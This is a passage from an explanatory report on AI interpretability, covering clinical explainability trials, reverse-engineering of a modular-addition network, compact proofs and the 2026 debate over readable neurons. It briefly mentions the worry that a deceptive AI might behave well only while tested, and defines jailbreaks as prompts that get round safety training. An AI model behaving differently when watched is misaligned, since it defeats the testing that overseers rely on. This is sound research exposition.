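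Results can also stop applying when conditions change. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicates the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. A model like that may become much less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment. Using the pneumonia model would itself have changed the conditions, because the low death rate among asthmatic patients depended on intensive care that they would no longer have received.

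A more recent study tested an AI system that alerts staff when a patient seems to be getting worse. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the alerts reduced the share of patients whose care had to be escalated by 10.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 20.1 points. Deaths did not fall. The study took place in one hospital and tested the model only together with the routine that nurses and doctors followed after an alert. A hospital with a different routine could not use such evidence to predict its own results.

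If a trial misses an AI system's errors, doctors may not notice them in ordinary practice either. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged that the drug worked better in them.

London proposes treating a model like a drug with a list of approved uses. Regulators would allow it only for tasks on which people had tested it, using varied data and trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. This would suit a program that reads mammograms, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which people use for tasks that nobody listed and which its developer may replace within months. A drug also cannot recognise that it is in a trial, but Jenner worried that a deceptive AI might behave well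 only while people were testing it.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. That position assumes that a doctor who makes the final decision will catch the tool's mistakes.

### The experiment with biased advice

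Regulators had hoped explanations would help doctors do this. The US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Rudin, too, thought the fault with the word "portable" could never have gone unnoticed if the model had been readable, or even if it had come with explanations.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the idea in a randomised experiment, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each studied nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.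 Two cases came without AI advice, as a baseline, six came with an AI model's predictions, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations of the AI's predictions, while the other 231 saw no explanations.

Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the accurate model's map highlighted relevant areas of the lung, while the biased model's map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, a fault the researchers had made as obvious as they could.

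Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Advice | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly protect the clinicians from the biased advice. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the picture and to ignore its advice, and called the result surprising. The figures also do not show that the heat maps did harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the drop of 9.1 points in arguing that people should verify AI outputs rather than explain them, but the biased advice caused that drop, and clinicians who saw no explanation did slightly worse.

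The survey was online, with no patient at risk, and the participants were younger than average for their professions. They also had only a few cases in which to discover the bias. Rudin could object that heat maps were the kind of explanation she had warned about.

### What later studies found

No one seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, but two reviews published in 2026 put it in context. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considered only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen of these measured whether explanations improved decisions. Explanations improved them in five, made no difference in six and made them worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

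Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 medical imaging studies. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong predictions. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, the researchers chose cases that the AI had got wrong, and clinicians went along with it in 86 per cent of them. The evidence is thin, since the typical study had ten clinicians and the reviewers rated 31 of the studies as at high risk of bias.

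There is fairly consistent evidence that explanations make doctors more trusting, but little evidence that they make doctors better at spotting errors. This is what we would expect to see if explanations gave false comfort. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a typical result. AI advice raised the clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent, and adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Some of the favourable studies could not have detected a problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice.

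Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 healthcare professionals assess breast cancer cases with an AI system that sometimes displayed a confidence score. High scores increased their trust in the system and lowered their accuracy.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists, some of whom had help from the language model GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain answer. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's mistakes.

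Their other figures make this doubtful. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4 per cent of the time if they saw its step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent if they saw the plain answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 per cent of cases rather than 75. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, although this left fewer cases in which it could have helped. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did worst with errors, following the top diagnosis 80 per cent of the time when both it and its justification were wrong.

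*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of the kind of model Rudin prefers. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model makes its own estimate by comparing parts of an image with parts of images from its training, so the comparisons it displays are part of how it works. The researchers wanted explanations with more detail than a heat map gives, and they cite earlier research in which many heat maps did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw the comparisons. The second drop could easily be chance, and some clinicians did worse with the comparisons. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest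 benefit, but it suggests that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be of little use to the reader.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice, though not much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Training people about AI does not remove the problem either, according to research cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026).

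Changing how doctors use the advice may work better. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, both studies that improved safety were designed to stop people from agreeing with the AI too readily. One added deliberate friction to the system, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as in a court. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias, though the task was simulated and the diseases were invented.

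The pneumonia researchers succeeded where the clinicians in Jabbour's study failed, partly because their task was easier. They read a general rule about all asthmatic patients before anyone had used the model, and they were free to reject it. Jabbour's clinicians saw a heat map for one patient at a time and had to work out from the highlighted bones that the model was judging age. A developer who compared the heat maps of several hundred patients would probably have noticed this quickly. Jabbour recommended that researchers look for biased behaviour before a model reaches the hospital.

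## A small network whose whole algorithm was recovered

Researchers have come close to reading the whole of a tiny neural network that only adds numbers. Neel Nanda led the best-known attempt, though he now thinks interpretability's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the network's algorithm. Other teams have since disputed parts of their account and filled a gap in it, which gives some idea of how much work full understanding takes.

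### How the network adds

The network does modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 is one more than 12. Nanda's team used 113 instead of 12. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

The network is a transformer, like today's language models, but it has only one layer. That layer has 512 neurons and four attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of the input to another. These dimensions work out to about 227,000 weights. The team trained the network on 30 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training questions but failed on the test questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the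 test questions correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network had evidently found a general method, and the team looked for it in the weights and activations. As either input number increased, the activations rose and fell in regular waves. A Fourier transform, a standard technique for splitting a signal into its frequencies, showed that the network relied on only five frequencies. Regular waves suggest movement round a circle, and the team concluded that the network adds like this:

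1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The network stores this angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it uses a similar identity to work out cos(w(a+b−c)).
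4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

The score for an answer c is therefore roughly

score(c) = Σ α cos(w(a+b−c))

where the sum runs over the five values of w, and α is the importance the network gives to each. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Every term in the sum reaches that maximum when c equals a + b modulo 113, and for no other c.

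The same method can be worked by hand modulo 7. If a = 3 and b = 6, their sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. At the lowest frequency, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 6 becomes 308.6 degrees. These add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The table gives cos(w(9−c)) for three frequencies, with every α set to 1.

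| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer has the highest score at every frequency. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, come fairly close at the lowest frequency, but different wrong answers score well at different frequencies, so the wrong answers have much lower totals. In base 113 the neighbours would score 0.998 at the lowest frequency, so a network needs several frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the rest.

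### The evidence

The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. A formula can fit a network's answers even if the network works in some other way, so the team also checked the internals. The weights from the neurons to the answers contained almost nothing except the five frequencies, and 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a single frequency.

The team then removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's error significantly. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the error by 70 per cent, so the other components had been slightly harmful. When the team deleted only the part of the neurons' output that carried the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

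This is strong evidence that people can sometimes recover a method from a network's weights even though nobody put it there. The team also used what they had learned to study the network's training. The network's test results had improved suddenly after a long period with no apparent change. But when the team measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, they found that the method had been forming gradually since about the 1,400th pass. It was largely complete by about the 9,400th, when the network began to lose what it had memorised and its test results jumped.

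Someone who watched only the answers would have missed the change until it was almost over. A developer would want earlier warning of a dangerous ability. But Nanda's team needed the finished network to know which frequencies to measure, and they could not have predicted when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The review also calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this tool most completely.

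### The clock and the pizza

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks could add in a different way. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda's team had found. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted the two numbers equally. Those networks used a different method, which the researchers called the "Pizza".

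A Pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half of w(a+b). All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, so the network only has to work out which thin slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. For each frequency the score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

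The second factor is the Clock's formula. The first factor shrinks towards zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. In the base 7 example, 3 and 6 are nearly opposite at the lowest frequency, and the first factor is only 0.22. At the next frequency it is 0.90. A larger factor on one circle can therefore make up for a small factor on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the answers right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent.

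"The Clock and the Pizza" reports a sharp switch between the two methods as researchers gradually changed how freely a network could use attention. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others used no circle. All of these networks gave the same answers, on a task that a child can learn.

The disagreement then moved to whether the Clock and the Pizza were two different methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that they are versions of one strategy, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when you divide it by 7 and 10 when you divide it by 13, it must be 10. In the same way, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few frequencies together identify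 it. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the base.

Later that year, an overlapping team examined trained networks that Zhong's team had published (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They found that the neurons of the supposed Clock network formed the same flat disc as those of the Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the network does not combine the two angles quite as Nanda's team described.

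There was also a gap in the original account. Nanda's team had described what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for Pizza networks almost two years later. They found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. As the number of neurons grows, the total approaches an integral:

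∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Here φ runs through a full turn, and ReLU, the operation each neuron performs, replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the Clock's formula again. Yip and colleagues also found that the Pizza network they studied had weaker waves at double the main frequencies, which compensated for its weak spots. As a result, the Clock's formula described the network's overall scores better than the Pizza's formula did.

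The researchers still agree that the networks use waves at a limited number of frequencies and that the score peaks at the right answer. Their dispute makes no difference to predicting what a network will answer, but it matters to anyone who wants to alter one step or notice when a network has started to compute something else. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different algorithms can match the same network equally well by the usual tests, and considers requiring only that an explanation let people predict or change what a network does. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in much the same way.

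### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers disagreed more seriously about networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and has to work out the result of applying one after the other. Permutations combined in this way form what mathematicians call a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. They supported this with experiments that removed parts of the networks. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task but concluded that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that move the first object to fifth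 place. In their account, a neuron receives one signal from each input, and the two signals cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's set. With 25 such sets, one for each pairing of object and place, a network can identify any permutation of five objects.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, which only distinguishes odd permutations from even ones. They also tested their own account by altering the networks. If it was right, reversing the sign of one of the two signals would stop them from cancelling out, while reversing both would not. As predicted, accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to zero when they reversed one signal and stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed both. They still warned that, even in a setting this simple, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's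 conclusions".

### Compact proofs

Experiments had not settled the dispute, and researchers needed a stricter way to score an explanation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed turning the explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. A better explanation should yield a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

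You can prove with no work that a network is right at least 0 per cent of the time, but that is uninformative. Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it takes the longest. An explanation of the network is useful to the extent that it lets you prove a higher accuracy than the first method with less work than the second. For example, if you know that a network ignores the order of its inputs, you can check one order and skip the others.

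The proof has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so it cannot assume that the network follows the explanation. It has to measure how far the network departs from the explanation and assume that every departure does as much damage as possible. A bad explanation therefore weakens the guarantee without making it false. This protects against false comfort, because the explanation can raise confidence only as far as the proof allows.

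Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small networks they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. They attend far more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to. The team wrote 102 kinds of proof that used different amounts of this explanation. The table gives three of them, with each proof's length measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

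| Method of proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | about 30 million |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

Because of how these networks are built, a network that is right on certain inputs containing at most three different numbers must also be right on the inputs that mix them. The middle proof uses this fact to reduce the number of cases from about 64⁴ to about 64³. It is millions of times shorter than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

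The shortest proofs gave much weaker guarantees, because the explanation did not match the networks exactly and the proofs had to allow for the worst case at every mismatch. Networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length, as the idea predicts, though the relationship was loose.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the dispute about permutations. They trained 100 networks and turned the coset explanation into a proof, but the proof could guarantee no more than 0 per cent accuracy for any of them. The matrix explanation did no better, because it left out how the neurons multiply the matrices. They then found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The networks had learned small sets of points in space, arranged so that each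 permutation only swaps the points with one another. This structure accounts for both the matrices and the cosets, so each team was partly right.

A proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, and the team found on inspection that many of these did not work as the explanation described. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and without the failed proofs they might have assumed that they understood them all.

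They also repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network that they knew could not work by cosets, and the results again appeared to support the coset account. The successful predictions had therefore been weaker evidence than they seemed. A failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation either. The coset account scored zero even though it was partly true, and a proof can fail because someone translated the explanation into it badly.

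Running every input through one of these networks took 2.2 seconds, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. Saving about 1.5 seconds doesn't justify the effort, but the method would be worthwhile for a network with too many possible inputs to try.

### Why the method is hard to scale

The worst-case reasoning that prevents false reassurance also makes large networks difficult to analyse. Yip and colleagues calculated by brute force that the rectangles in their Pizza network approximated the true area with an error of 3 to 5 per cent. With a short calculation, they could prove only that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent. Some rectangles are too big and others too small, so their errors partly cancel out, but the team had no short way to prove this.

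Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. An explanation leaves something out at every step, and the remainder looks like noise. In practice the noise may do little harm, but if nobody knows why, the proof has to assume that the errors all add up in the worst direction. When the team simplified several matrices in their network separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. That was in a network with one layer. With more layers, an error bound typically follows the rule

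error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2, for illustration, the proof has to allow for a small error in the first layer to grow about a millionfold over the next twenty. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, in terms a person could follow, of why the errors in a real network stay small.

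People also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to avoid this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that produces one list of features for many layers at once. In principle, anyone who has trained a crosscoder on a model can turn it into a proof by following a fixed procedure. The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. They proved something useful about single layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, and they state that the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

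Other recent work proves less ambitious results. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, take an observation about one input, such as which words a model attends to most, and prove that it holds for slightly altered versions of that input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers provable guarantees about which parts of a network carry out a task, but it depends on verification tools that its researchers say are still limited for the most advanced models.

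Even if these tools improve, a language model will remain harder to explain than the adding network. Nanda's team knew the right answer to every question and could choose a task with a simple mathematical structure. They still needed a lot of manual work to explain a network that does one thing, and they expected larger models to need automated methods. Nobody can prove that a language model is safe or gives good advice, because neither has an exact definition. The work on the adding network therefore doesn't show how much of a large model has a structure simple enough to write down.

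Gross and colleagues suggested giving up certainty to make progress, by replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, has since developed a method of this kind. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output from its weights, with less computation than running it on many random inputs. The researchers hope the approach will eventually help with rare events, which random tests seldom catch. So far they have demonstrated it on untrained networks, whose weights are random.

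## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are readable

The adding network was unusually easy to read, because 433 of its 512 neurons each closely followed a single frequency. For years most researchers believed that language models contained nothing so tidy and that studying their neurons one at a time was hopeless. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had helped to discover some of that evidence.

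### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

The discouraging results are several years old. The most famous comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it seems to respond to several unrelated things. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer.

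Superposition became the leading explanation. On this account, a network that runs out of neurons starts to store unrelated features together, simply because they rarely get in each other's way. A layer with two neurons can keep two features completely separate, one on each neuron. It can also hold three features that overlap, for example with these activations:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
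|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer detects a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's row and adding the two results, counting a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The total for A is then 1 and the totals for B and C are −0.5, so the network detects only A. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the totals for both features fall to 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and the network detects nothing. The method therefore works only for features that seldom occur together.

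Neuron 1 reacts to all three features, so someone who watched only that neuron would see nothing in common among the things that activate it. The network could have arranged the features in other ways that worked equally well. If real networks are like this, the mixture of things that activates a neuron is almost arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study anything else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), listed on Anthropic's interpretability research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, used small artificial networks in which researchers could trace exactly how such mixtures arise.

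Two projects in 2023 made single neurons look even less promising. The first, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, used one language model to explain the neurons of another. About 1.7 per cent of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the second, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

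Some evidence was more encouraging. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of seven language models, found features in superposition in the early layers but neurons that seemed dedicated to single features in the middle ones. In July 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still gave a similar account, in which a network may reserve neurons for its most important or frequent features and have the rest share neurons.

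A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe, and describes three ways a neuron could be polysemantic without it.

### Cammarata's explanation

Cammarata re-examined the original examples and now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. He also argues that if the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, a later neuron would have to extract it, and he says none does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

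He attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to new things, each related to something it already responded to but not necessarily to what it first detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary in the finished neuron, but someone who had followed its training could explain every step.

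Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with improvements developed since then to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, and that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes are broadly legible. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition would lead one to expect unrelated features to share neurons in the smallest versions.

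This is good evidence that an image classifier does not need arbitrary mixtures, but it may not hold for every network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Its neurons mostly have one meaning each, and its designers used it to trace how compression produces neurons with several meanings, so a lack of room may still matter in some networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, certain combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons.

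### The estimate of 90 per cent

Cammarata's best-known estimate is that roughly 90 per cent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron computes

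a = SiLU(g) × u

where a is the activation, and g and u are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The function SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero, so g works as a gate. When the gate is open, a has the same sign as u. The neuron then multiplies a by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. A positive activation therefore adds some amount of w, while a negative one subtracts it. The two can have quite different effects, so it is reasonable to count them separately.

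The estimate depends on how far down the range of activations you look. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone has to decide whether these responses count as one job or several. Faulty tools can also make a neuron look less readable than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

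Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. He took the overall score out of a draft, then put it back because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He says people should not rely too heavily on the score.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) supports the caveat about weak activations. It compares neurons with transcoders, which are learned substitutes for a layer's neurons. At their strongest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features, but across the full range they were noticeably harder. Some concepts also seemed to have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons and transcoder features that detect particular two-word phrases, and checked whether the text that activated each candidate most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 per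 cent of the phrases with a transcoder, and for almost none with the same model's neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski still concluded that neurons are a better basis for interpretability than researchers had assumed. The transcoders had been trained to find a better basis than neurons, but in the later layers of many models, over half of their feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

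### Tests of what neurons do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire co-written by Cammarata, reports some of the measurements that the essay lacked. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts. For each token, or piece of text, a component called a router chooses a few experts. The researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for each token and set the others to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

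Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2, for example, means a typical probability of e^−2, or 13.5 per cent. A 2.9 per cent rise in that loss would lower the probability to 12.8 per cent. So the weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, contribute little to ordinary predictions, and this makes Cammarata's focus on the strong ones more reasonable.

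But an average can hide a rare failure. If removing the weak activations doubled the loss on one text in a thousand and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. Anyone worried about how a model behaves in unusual situations would need to test those situations separately.

The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activity into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

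The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways. First, another AI used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that an AI had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. Finally, an AI used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the most impressive result, because a description that merely fitted the examples it came from would be unlikely to produce it.

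All three results could depend on the kind of text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would also work for gibberish, for patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. That standard is hard to meet when explaining a neuron that detects Colorado, because anyone can see whether a prompt mentions Colorado.

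### What neurons write

Most earlier work had labelled neurons by the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's Fellows programme, instead examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions on two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

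Shone and Dunlap translated neurons' outputs into words using a tool called the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved outputs from one layer to another and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers.

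These findings concern a different question from Cammarata's. A neuron that adds "John" has one effect, even if a dozen unrelated subjects can activate it. You still need to know those subjects to predict when it will be active. The J-lens may also miss outputs that a model could not put into words.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a fact is not stored in one place. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so a person can still read them individually.

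### Larger models need more neurons

The Goodfire team had measured how few neurons matter in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The researchers fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. The table covers the four families of dense models, which do not divide their neurons among experts.

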